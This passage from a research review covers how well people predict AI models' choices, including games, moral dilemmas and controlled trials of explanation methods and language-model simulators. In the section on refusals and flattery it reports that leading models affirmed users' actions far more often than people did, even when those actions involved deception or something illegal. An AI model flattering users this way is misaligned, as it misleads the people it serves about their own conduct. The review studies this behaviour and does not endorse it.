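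He and colleagues also worked out how projection affects someone deciding whether to let a model choose for them. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the best one, and a rough default gives an average loss of 1. The user sees only half of the model's bias ($r = 0.5$), and studying the problem properly would take too much effort. If the model is off by 3, the user believes it is off by 1.5, expects a loss of 2.25, and sensibly keeps the default. If the developer then improves the model so that it is off by 1.8, the user believes it is off by 0.9, expects a loss of 0.81, and lets the model choose. The actual loss is 3.24, more than three times the average loss from the default.

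A user with accurate beliefs would have refused both models. Self-projection causes a similar mistake. In the theory, it mostly hurts people with moderately unusual preferences. People with very unusual preferences can tell that the model won't share them, so they keep making their own decisions.

### Experience, and a comparison with predicting people

Participants who used AI at least two days a week were about as inaccurate in their predictions as the rest, and so were paying subscribers and people who had used ChatGPT before. The estimate for frequent users is precise enough to rule out an advantage of more than about three points on the 100-point scale. Experience may not help because ordinary use gives people little feedback on questions such as how many tokens a chatbot would give to a stranger.

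Two other groups predicted somewhat better. Errors were about 8% smaller among participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to humans', and about 15% smaller among the 11% who copied text from the page during the experiment. He and colleagues suspect that some of those who copied text had asked a language model.

In September 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choice of other people instead of a chatbot's. They were far more accurate, predicting a gift of 23.93 tokens when the true average was 20.13 and a cooperation rate of 56% when it was 55%. On the same problems, the first group's predictions about GPT-4o were off by 17 tokens and 41 percentage points. The second group was older and less generous, so the researchers give the comparison little weight, but differences between the samples are unlikely to explain gaps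 this large.

The two groups' predictions were often almost the same, though. In the guessing game, the first group expected an average guess of 48.6 from the chatbot, and the second expected 48.5 from people. Self-projection was also about equally strong in both groups. Participants appear to have applied roughly the same intuition about people to both targets, and it worked for predicting people.

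### Changing the model

The participants were predicting the choices of "an AI chatbot", but chatbots choose differently, so no single prediction could have been right about all of them. When He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models of the time, GPT-4o-mini gave away 31 of the 100 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

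The accuracy scores change accordingly. The predicted gift of 31.68 tokens scores 0.20 against GPT-4o but 0.94 against GPT-4o-mini, although the participants knew no more about one model than the other. Across the four models and nine problems, five of the 36 scores are above 0.5. People therefore overestimate a model's similarity to humans in most of these cases, but the size of the error is specific to one model and one set of instructions. GPT-4o also had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and current models that reason before they answer may choose differently.

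Self-projection doesn't have this problem, because the slopes come only from people's choices and predictions. They would have been the same if the chatbot had been any other model.

### Games against language models

People's moves in a strategic game can reveal what they expect from an opponent. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-player guessing game. Each player chose a number, and whoever was closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. A player who expects low numbers should choose a low number too, and if everyone follows this reasoning through, they all choose zero.

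The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Three students (4%) chose zero against other students, and eleven (15%) chose it against the models. When asked why, six of the eleven mentioned the models' ability to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize.

Both models (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2) had chosen 50, the middle of the scale. The students who expected zero were therefore as wrong as they could be, yet they won, because any number below 50 wins the whole prize against two opponents who both choose 50. Winnings in a game can thus be a very poor measure of how well people predict their opponents.

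The drop from 29 to 23 is also less certain than it looks, because everyone played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which this version was the first game, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer significant.

Online participants in the guessing game run by He and colleagues made the opposite mistake, expecting about 49 from a model that chose 24. The students seem to have overestimated how far a model would reason, while the online participants underestimated it. Both mistakes could be explained by people projecting their own reasoning onto the model. The students, mostly from quantitative subjects, chose fairly low numbers themselves, while the online participants chose 51 on average. But the experiments also used different models and different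 numbers of players, and only He and colleagues directly asked participants to predict the model's choice.

In more recent games, too, people's predictions are hard to infer from their moves. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 and let them chat with it. At first, people cooperated about as much as earlier participants had with each other. They may have expected GPT-5.2 to return their cooperation, which would make cooperating worthwhile in a repeated game, or they may have cooperated out of habit.

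"Expecting" something from a model can also mean thinking that it ought to behave that way. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States about this kind of expectation. When a language model divided money on someone's behalf and the recipient had no say, people judged its offers less appropriate than a human's. This finding is about norms rather than predictions, since people can hold a model to a stricter standard without predicting that it will meet it.

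### Moral dilemmas

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it toward one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Someone who accepts both sacrifices because they save more lives gives the utilitarian answer.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), people read advice on moral dilemmas from advisors described as human or AI, and in one study rated how surprising it was. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when a human gave utilitarian advice. The advisors were fictional, so the ratings show a stereotype of AI but not whether it is accurate.

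Tests of real models suggest that it is accurate only in places. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put both dilemmas to four OpenAI models, 100 times for each of several wordings. These are GPT-4o's results for three of them:

| Wording | Trolley: "yes" | Footbridge: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Names the dilemma and asks "Should I...?" | 14% | 0% |
| Describes the situation in full | 100% | 0% |
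| Asks whether the act is "morally permissible" | 99% | 0% |

With the first wording, GPT-4o said yes to pulling the lever in 14% of cases, said no about as often, and refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. Someone who predicted a utilitarian answer would have been wrong most of the time with this wording, right almost every time with two other wordings, and wrong every time in the footbridge case.

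Projecting people in general would have worked better here than the stereotype of a calculating machine. People also accept the sacrifice more readily in cases like the lever than in cases like the footbridge, as Myers and Everett note, and GPT-4o had an extreme version of the same pattern. This isn't a general rule either. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, approved of pushing the man 92% of the time when the question was whether it was permissible, and at most 7% of the time otherwise. (It also answered "yes" to a trolley question in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may not express a moral view at all.)

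GPT-4o's answers also changed with the date, in a way that no theory of its values would have helped anyone predict. It answered yes to the first trolley wording 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% of the time nine days later, although its version number hadn't changed.

People may partly expect this kind of inconsistency. In another of Myers and Everett's studies, 189 participants compared three advisors on whether a man should smother a crying baby to save people hiding from soldiers. One advisor always said no, and another changed to yes when the number of people saved rose from five to 100. The third changed to yes only when the man would use a pillow instead of his hand, which shouldn't matter. Participants learned that at least one advisor was an AI, and they rated the third the least likely to be human. People expect an AI to count lives, but apparently they also expect it to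 be swayed by irrelevant details. Himmelreich's results fit the second expectation better.

### Refusals and flattery

A refusal is also a choice, and the trolley results show that whether a model refuses can depend on a phrase such as "Should I". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) comes closest to measuring what people expect. It recorded which behavior 480 people expected from a model, as part of a study of how refusals affect users. Such expectations could count as a baseline only after being compared with what a model actually does.

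The two kinds of projection should have opposite results when a model flatters its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or something illegal. If people would approve of 40 out of 100 such actions, the models would approve of about 60. An observer who expects a typical human reaction from a model will therefore predict too little approval. But a user who thinks they behaved well, and assumes the model will agree, will be right more often than they would be about a human listener. The model can match the user's view because it has just read their side of the quarrel, whereas GPT-4o had no information about the tastes of He and colleagues' participants and so couldn't match them.

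## Experiments that compare people with and without explanations

When people have little idea what a model will do, as in the experiment with GPT-4o's choices about money, an explanation could improve their predictions a lot. To test whether it does, researchers ask two groups to predict the same model's behavior and show explanations to one group but not to the other, the control group. The control group's accuracy is the no-explanation baseline. It reflects both intuition and anything the group has learned from examples of the model's behavior, and experiments differ greatly in how many examples they allow.

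In most of these trials, explanations improved predictions by a few percentage points or not at all. The improvement was clearest when the model relied on something people would not have guessed.

### Feedback without explanations

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model for visual question answering (VQA), which means answering questions about pictures. The model, called Vicki, chose from 1,000 possible answers and had some quirks. For example, when asked about the color of the grass in a picture without any grass, Vicki might answer "blue" because blue was the main color in the picture.

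The researchers recruited 280 crowd workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 pictures: 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

Workers who had neither explanations nor feedback were right 62.7% of the time about whether Vicki would succeed, compared with 58.3% for always predicting success. They predicted Vicki's exact answer correctly 21.3% of the time. Always guessing "no", Vicki's most common answer, would have scored 13.4%, and guessing Vicki's most common answer to each question would have scored 31.4%. The task-solving shortcut helped little here because the researchers had paired questions with pictures at random, and most such pairs make no sense.

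Other workers learned what Vicki had done after each practice prediction. On the test, they were 13.1 points more accurate at predicting whether Vicki would succeed or fail, and they predicted its exact answer 51.1% of the time. They had discovered, for instance, that Vicki answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time.

Workers saw one of three kinds of explanation, and none made a statistically significant difference to how well they predicted Vicki, with or without feedback. One was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The other two were heatmaps marking the parts of the picture that had most influenced the model.

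The bar chart may have contained too little information. A program trained to predict Vicki's failures from the same five numbers was right only 61.4% of the time, slightly less often than workers who knew nothing about Vicki. The heatmaps were more informative. A program that used the question and one kind of heatmap was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 65% for a program that used the question and ordinary features of the picture. But these programs learned from a large collection of examples, while the workers learned from 50 at most. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

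### Predictions about text and tables

Hase and Bansal compared each student's accuracy before and after seeing explanations. They used the network that labeled movie reviews and another that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, that nearly guarantees the model's output. The prototype method shows the example most similar to the input among those the model has learned. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that changes the output. The composite method combines the other four.

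The table gives the baseline and the change after explanations in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

| | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 62.7 ± 7.1 | 70.7 ± 7.0 | 69.7 ± 6.2 | 63.1 ± 7.9 |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
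| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on the income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no method helped, so this is weak evidence for either method. The other 18 results are equally weak evidence that the methods don't help. Given the margin of error, for example, LIME's effect on the reviews could be anything from a loss of nine points to a gain of eleven.

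Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the students saw the same items twice, always without explanations first. Any improvement in this before-and-after design could therefore come partly from practice. Using separate groups avoids this problem.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used separate groups of about 25 people each and two models that labeled hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. The other was BERT, a neural network for text. Both models were right almost 90% of the time, while people are right only about 60% of the time on this task.

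The control group in this trial had many chances to learn how the model behaved. Participants guessed the model's label for a review, learned the answer, and then edited the review to make the model less confident in its label. The model's output changed as they typed, so over 30 reviews the average participant saw its output for about 225 different texts. The other groups did the same tasks but also saw explanations, mostly highlighted words, on the 20 practice reviews.

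The control group for the linear model correctly predicted the model's labels 53.1% of the time (95% interval 50% to 57%). The group that saw each word's actual weight scored 54.5% (51% to 58%). For BERT, the control group scored 57.1% (54% to 61%), and the four groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%. None of the differences was significant.

The formula for the task-solving shortcut gives a useful comparison. If a person is right about 60% of the reviews and a model about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on

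$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

of them. People who had never seen either model could therefore have scored about as well by deciding for themselves which reviews were fake. The linear model's result is especially striking because researchers usually regard such models as easy to interpret.

One group nevertheless learned something about how to change BERT's label. It saw lists of the words most closely associated with each label, which the researchers got by training a linear model to imitate BERT. On test reviews, without the lists in view, this group's edits changed BERT's label 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the control group. But it predicted BERT's labels no better than the control group did. Arora and colleagues argue that people may learn a few of the associations a model uses without learning how the model combines them. Someone who knows that BERT associates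 a certain word with fake reviews can delete the word, but to predict the label they have to weigh it against every other word in the review.

### Heatmaps and examples for image classifiers

Heatmaps produced both the largest improvement in these trials and a complete failure. Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three pairs of labels:

- *Huskies and wolves:* the classifier had learned from a biased set of photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
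- *Leaves:* the classifier distinguished two plant families that lay people don't know and can't tell apart by leaf shape.
- *Kit foxes and red foxes:* the classifier was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused the two.

Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, predicted its labels for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. The control group saw only pictures and labels during practice. The other groups also saw heatmaps, and one of these groups saw a map unrelated to the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests. The classifier was right about half the pictures for the huskies and wolves and for the foxes, so recognizing the animals didn't help participants predict its labels.

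These are the average accuracies over the three tests for the control group, the unrelated map and four of the six methods:

| Shown during practice | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
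| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

With about 30 people in each group, chance alone could move any of these figures by four points or more. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than labels alone for the huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and a method called Integrated Gradients were significantly better for the leaves. No method was significantly better for the foxes, and Grad-CAM, the best method for the huskies and wolves, had the lowest score of all there.

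The researchers think this is because a heatmap shows *where* the important part of a picture is but not *what* about it matters. If the map highlights snow behind a husky, a participant can look for snow in the next picture. If it highlights a fox's ears, and the other species also has ears, the participant still doesn't know whether their size, shape or color made the difference. Colin and colleagues support this with their finding that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar for both labels. However, they compared only three pairs of labels, which also differ in many other ways.

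They also checked whether a standard automatic test reflects how useful heatmaps are to people. The test removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Heatmaps that did well on this test were not more useful to people, and some of those that did best were among the least useful.

#### Examples as the control

Explanations have to be more useful to show a benefit over a control group that sees well-chosen examples. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison using Two4Two, a collection of computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved in toward the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has them moved outward. In the training pictures, color and block shape were also related to the kind of animal, though less obviously.

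Participants judged whether the network used each of five features to tell the animals apart, which is a different task from predicting its outputs. The network used the legs, color and block shape, but not the background or the animal's posture. Someone who knew only how the animals differ would probably say that it used just the legs, and would be right about three of the five features.

The control group saw 50 pictures in a grid, arranged by the network's output, from high confidence in the label Peeky to high confidence in the label Stretchy. These 71 people were right 80.8% of the time. Another 62 saw counterfactuals, rows of pictures in which one animal changes gradually as the network's output moves from one label to the other. They were right 84.5% of the time, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.44).

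A third group of 59 people saw what researchers call concepts, which are regions that the network had represented in similar ways. They were right 32.2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. One participant complained that the highlights always covered at least the whole animal, which made it impossible to tell whether the legs, the color or something else was important.

The totals for examples and counterfactuals were similar, but the results differed in two ways. Counterfactuals helped more people recognize that color mattered (82%, compared with 59% of the control group), but fewer people correctly dismissed the background (79%, compared with 96%). The background changed very slightly in the counterfactual pictures, and of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 concluded that it mattered.

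### Placebo explanations

People who receive an explanation also see a fuller screen, have a reason to look longer and may feel that they ought to do better. A difference between them and a group with no explanation might therefore have nothing to do with the explanation's content. A placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no information about the model, helps separate the effect of the content from these other effects.

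*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes an experiment with 796 people that included a placebo group. Each participant compared ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and chose the model in each pair that they thought would be more accurate in practice. Bar charts showed how important features such as the number of bedrooms supposedly were to each model. In the placebo group, the features and the lengths of the bars were random.

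The placebo group should have scored 50% but scored 54.8%. It scored 49.5% with the smaller set of listing features and 60.2% with the larger set. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the example listing, which was also on the screen, although they were told not to rely on that alone. This strategy gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs with the smaller set and six with the larger one, close to the group's actual scores.

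The real explanations look less helpful when compared with the placebo, a chart of random bars, than with chance. With the larger set of features, people who saw charts from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, scored 69.5%. That is 19.5 points above chance but only 9.3 above the placebo. With the smaller set, SHAP beat the placebo by three points. People who saw charts of the weights in ridge regression, a kind of linear model, scored 46.7% with the larger set, more than 13 points below the placebo.

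A placebo cannot replace a plain control group, because it may do harm. Random bars are false information, and people who believe them may do worse than people who see nothing, which would make the real explanation look better than it is. Colin and colleagues included both kinds of control. They used the unrelated map to check whether explanations help only by making participants more engaged. They report that this map made predictions worse, but only by three or four points for two pairs of labels, and it seemed to help slightly for the third. Differences this small could be due to chance. A harmful placebo probably doesn't explain Grad-CAM's success with the huskies and wolves, because Grad-CAM beat both control groups by more than 20 points.

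#### Trials with no control group

Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies of 50 people each for *HIVE* (2022), with neither kind of control group. In some, participants saw a photograph with a heatmap for each of four possible labels and had to choose the label that the classifier had given. The researchers hid the label names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. Without heatmaps, the four options would have been identical, so the researchers compared the results with the 25% expected by chance.

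People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps of bird photographs identified the classifier's label 69.2% of the time when the label was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. With ImageNet photographs, the figures were 48.0% and 35.6%. Individuals varied so much that each average is uncertain by about seven to nine points.

Chance is the right baseline for people who see no heatmaps, but participants who see them could beat it without understanding the classifier. They could choose the heatmap that covers the bird most neatly, assuming that a good classifier looks at the bird. In another task, participants chose the label they thought was *correct*. When the classifier was right, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with the bird photographs, almost the same as when they tried to predict its label. When it was wrong, they found the correct label only 26.4% of the time. A placebo group with heatmaps from an unrelated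 network would have shown how often people succeed by judging neatness alone.

The lack of a control group matters more for the study's best-known result. When participants saw one label's explanation at a time, they accepted 72.4% of the classifier's correct labels and 67.2% of its wrong ones (again for Grad-CAM and birds). Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and warn that explanations lead people to trust wrong answers. But participants might have accepted most labels without explanations too, since *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) found that people expect an AI to be mostly correct. Only a control group could show whether explanations increase that trust.

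### Gains in confidence

Hong and Roth's experiment, in which volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, measured confidence as well as accuracy. The model's explanations of its original answers raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. The results for each kind of altered question are based on 100 questions:

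| Change to the original question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Related term in place of a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| New question written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Overturned assumption | 36% | 40% |

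The overall improvement is 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no margin of error, but with this many answers a difference of two points could easily be luck. The same people took part in both phases, always with the explanations second, so practice could have contributed. The paper's conclusion that explanations "consistently improve" human accuracy is therefore too strong. The differences between the rows are much larger than the effect of the explanations, and a researcher who used only one kind of question could have reported a baseline anywhere from 36% to 82%.

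The instructions may have influenced that baseline by encouraging the volunteers' habit of predicting the same answer again. The written guidelines listed typical patterns for the first phase, such as expecting the same answer under the same conditions and the opposite answer under reversed ones.

The volunteers' comments suggest why confidence rose so much more than accuracy. When the altered question was nearly the same as the original, the explanation often confirmed a guess that was already right. In other cases it was persuasive but irrelevant. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a plausible detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. (Language models that take the place of human predictors seem to benefit more.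 In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points.)

Asking people to rate an explanation is no substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model. The students in Hase and Bansal's study rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data, although they improved accuracy on the income records by only 0.3 percentage points. In the counterfactual test, the researchers found no evidence that students were more likely to answer correctly when they rated an explanation higher. Ratings could still be slightly informative, because the estimates for the reviews range from a 2.9-point drop in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise when a rating goes from 4 to 5.

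People may value explanations even when these don't help them much. In a study by Kim and colleagues, most participants struggled to use a classifier's explanations. The researchers then asked participants how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for education, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as driving.

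### When the model relies on an unexpected cue

An explanation can improve a prediction only if the person would otherwise have been wrong. That is most likely when the model relies on something the person doesn't expect, as the husky and wolf classifier did. People naturally look at the animal, and the heatmaps drew their attention to the background. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, participants found explanations more helpful when the AI was wrong. In the trials with single units of image networks, reference images also helped most when people could do little better than guess without them.

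In a small example from text, the network labeled the review beginning "Pretty much sucks" as positive both before and after an edit. Three of six predictions about the edited version were right before the students saw an explanation, and five of six were right afterward. LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that made the network's output positive, and the edit kept both.

But explanations don't always help people predict an unexpected output. Hase and Bansal's network also labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It labeled an edited version that began "A teary film" negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right even with explanations. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" guaranteed a positive label. The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and couldn't be used to predict the new label. Hong and Roth's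 volunteers had the same difficulty with overturned assumptions, because the model's explanation often didn't mention the condition that had changed. The fox heatmaps had a similar flaw, since they marked a region without identifying the feature to look for.

For an explanation to help, people must also be unable to find the cue without it. Vicki had many quirks, but people learned enough of them from 50 examples with feedback that explanations added no detectable benefit. In Two4Two, nearly everyone noticed the block shape from examples alone, and counterfactuals helped mainly with color, which the researchers had made harder to see.

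Even a good explanation of a rare habit may not improve someone's overall accuracy. Suppose that a model with two possible outputs departs from what people expect on a fraction $u$ of inputs. A person who always predicts the expected output is right on the other $1-u$. Now suppose an explanation helps this person catch a fraction $c$ of the departures, but also makes them wrongly predict a departure on a fraction $f$ of the ordinary inputs. Their accuracy changes by

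$$uc - (1-u)f$$

If the explanation reveals half of the departures ($c = 0.5$) and causes false alarms on a tenth of ordinary inputs ($f = 0.1$), accuracy rises by 20 points on a test where half of the inputs are departures. In everyday use, where perhaps one input in 20 is a departure, the same person's accuracy falls by seven points with the same explanation. They could avoid this loss by predicting a departure only when they are fairly sure, but they would need to know how rare departures are, and from a balanced test they would learn that departures are common.

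## Language models in place of human predictors

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and most of those in the previous section compared only a few explanation methods. Researchers therefore often replace the human predictor with a language model, called a *simulator*. The simulator receives the same inputs, with or without explanations, and predicts what another model will do.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is attractive to use language models in place of human predictors. A developer who uses software to try hundreds of settings for an explanation method can't run a new trial with people for each one. Some methods also produce more explanations than people could check. In 2023, for example, Bills and others produced an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

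A language model used as a simulator has been trained on the same kinds of text as the models it predicts, and it can solve many of the test tasks itself. Its no-explanation baseline may therefore be high and may differ from a person's. If explanations improve its predictions only a little, they may contain little information, or the simulator may not have used or needed them.

### Questions without right answers

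ALMANACS is a collection of yes/no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and flattery. Mills and colleagues chose questions without right answers so that a simulator couldn't predict a model's answers by solving the questions itself. If a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, for example, a calculus lesson would help a simulator predict its answers, even though the lesson contains no information about the model.

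The questions came from templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks. In the test questions, some of the blanks contained phrases that did not occur in the example questions, so a simulator couldn't succeed just by finding a near-identical example. The simulator, GPT-4, predicted the answers of two small models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar example questions with the model's answers and estimated the probability that the model would say yes.

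In the control condition, GPT-4 saw nothing else. In the other four conditions, each example came with an explanation:

- *Counterfactual:* a similar question that the model had answered differently.
- *Rationalization:* the model's own written reasoning.
- *Attention:* a list of the words that received the most weight in the model's final layer.
- *Integrated Gradients:* a list of the words that had the most influence on the answer, according to a mathematical method.

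The explanations came only with the examples and never with the test question, so they could not reveal its answer. If the model says yes with probability $y$ and the simulator predicts $\tilde{y}$, the error is

$$y\ln\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for a perfect prediction. Predicting 50% when the true probability is 70% gives an error of about 0.08. These are the average errors over all topics:

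| Prediction method | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average answer | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 without explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 with attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably beat the control, but explanations sometimes helped or hurt on individual topics. Counterfactuals reduced the error in predicting Flan-Alpaca's answers about flattery from 0.19 to 0.15, while Vicuna's rationalizations raised the error on one topic from 0.12 to 0.27. Both models and the simulator are now very old, so these results are weak evidence about current explanations.

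Mills and colleagues also checked that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They replaced the language model it was predicting with a simple formula that scored each blank and converted the weighted sum of the scores into a probability. GPT-4's error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which blanks and phrases mattered, and 0.16 with the exact weights. The four methods' failure therefore wasn't due to a general inability of GPT-4 to use explanations.

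Without explanations, GPT-4 did worse at predicting the formula than it would have by always guessing the average answer, which would have given an error of 0.41. With the real language models, it did much better than that method. GPT-4 may tend to predict the kinds of answers that language models usually give, which would help it predict Flan-Alpaca but make it worse at predicting an arbitrary formula.

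### Do simulators predict like people?

Mills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ten people, who each worked for 40 hours and together made predictions for 1,848 prompts on five of the topics. The people saw the same ten examples as GPT-4, so they had some training. Overall, no explanation method gave clearly different results from the control for either the people or GPT-4.

GPT-4 predicted more accurately than the people did for almost every topic and type of explanation. On hiring decisions, rationalizations and lists of important words improved the people's predictions but made no difference to GPT-4's. The researchers conclude that their test is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to mistake a useless one for a useful one. This is plausible, since a better predictor needs less help.

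The overall agreement is weak evidence that a simulator can replace people. Two experiments with wide margins of error can easily both fail to find an effect. Similar averages also don't show that people and GPT-4 found the same questions hard or the same explanations useful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used GPT-5-mini as its main simulator, calls it an open question how closely such results match human predictions.

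### Predicting a classifier from the names of its labels

Poché and colleagues found that simulators can predict a classifier surprisingly well when they know only the names of its labels. They rebuilt and extended ConSim, an automated test from 2025, using six collections of text. For example, one classifier labeled short biographies by profession, and another labeled movie reviews as positive or negative.

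In the full version of the test, a simulator reads 20 texts with the classifier's labels and some explanations, and then predicts how the classifier labeled 20 new texts. The classifier mislabeled half of the texts, so a simulator that always gives the correct label should score only 0.5, as with Hase and Bansal's movie reviews.

In the simplest version, the simulator sees no examples and no explanations, only a description of the task and the names of the labels. Simulators still scored above 0.7 on several of the collections. To see what this implies, let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct labels that the simulator matches and $e$ the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Since half of the texts are errors,

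$$\text{score} = \frac{a+e}{2}$$

A score of 0.7 requires $a+e=1.4$, and $a$ cannot be greater than 1, so $e$ must be at least 0.4. This means the simulator gave the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors, although it had no information about that classifier. If it matched only 90% of the correct labels, it matched half of the errors.

The most likely reason is that the same texts mislead both the classifier and the simulator. For the biographies, the researchers deliberately used groups of professions that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. A surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's can fool a simulator too, and some of the "correct" labels may be doubtful. Balancing a test between correct labels and errors removes the advantage of knowing the right answer, but a simulator that makes the same mistakes as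 the classifier still has an advantage.

The result was the opposite on IMDB, a collection of movie reviews, where the simulators solved the task instead of predicting the classifier. Simulators that knew only the label names gave the correct label more than 90% of the time, but simulators agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, with or without explanations.

#### Small gains from explanations

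Poché and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: lists of influential words, written rationales, and "concepts", which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity described by the words that activate them most. Concepts helped most, but they typically raised three simulators' scores by only one to three points out of 100. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without.

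The quality of the concepts seemed to matter little. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the label "dentist" to a concept described by words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method found that a concept described by "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" counted against the label. The first description sounds far more informative, but both methods had an average score of 0.712 for this group.

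Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's label even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores. (Zhou and Firestone's participants also did no better when they tried to think like a machine.)

Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators mostly relied on the task-solving shortcut, but acknowledge that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance", and the shortcut was less reliable. The simulators were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

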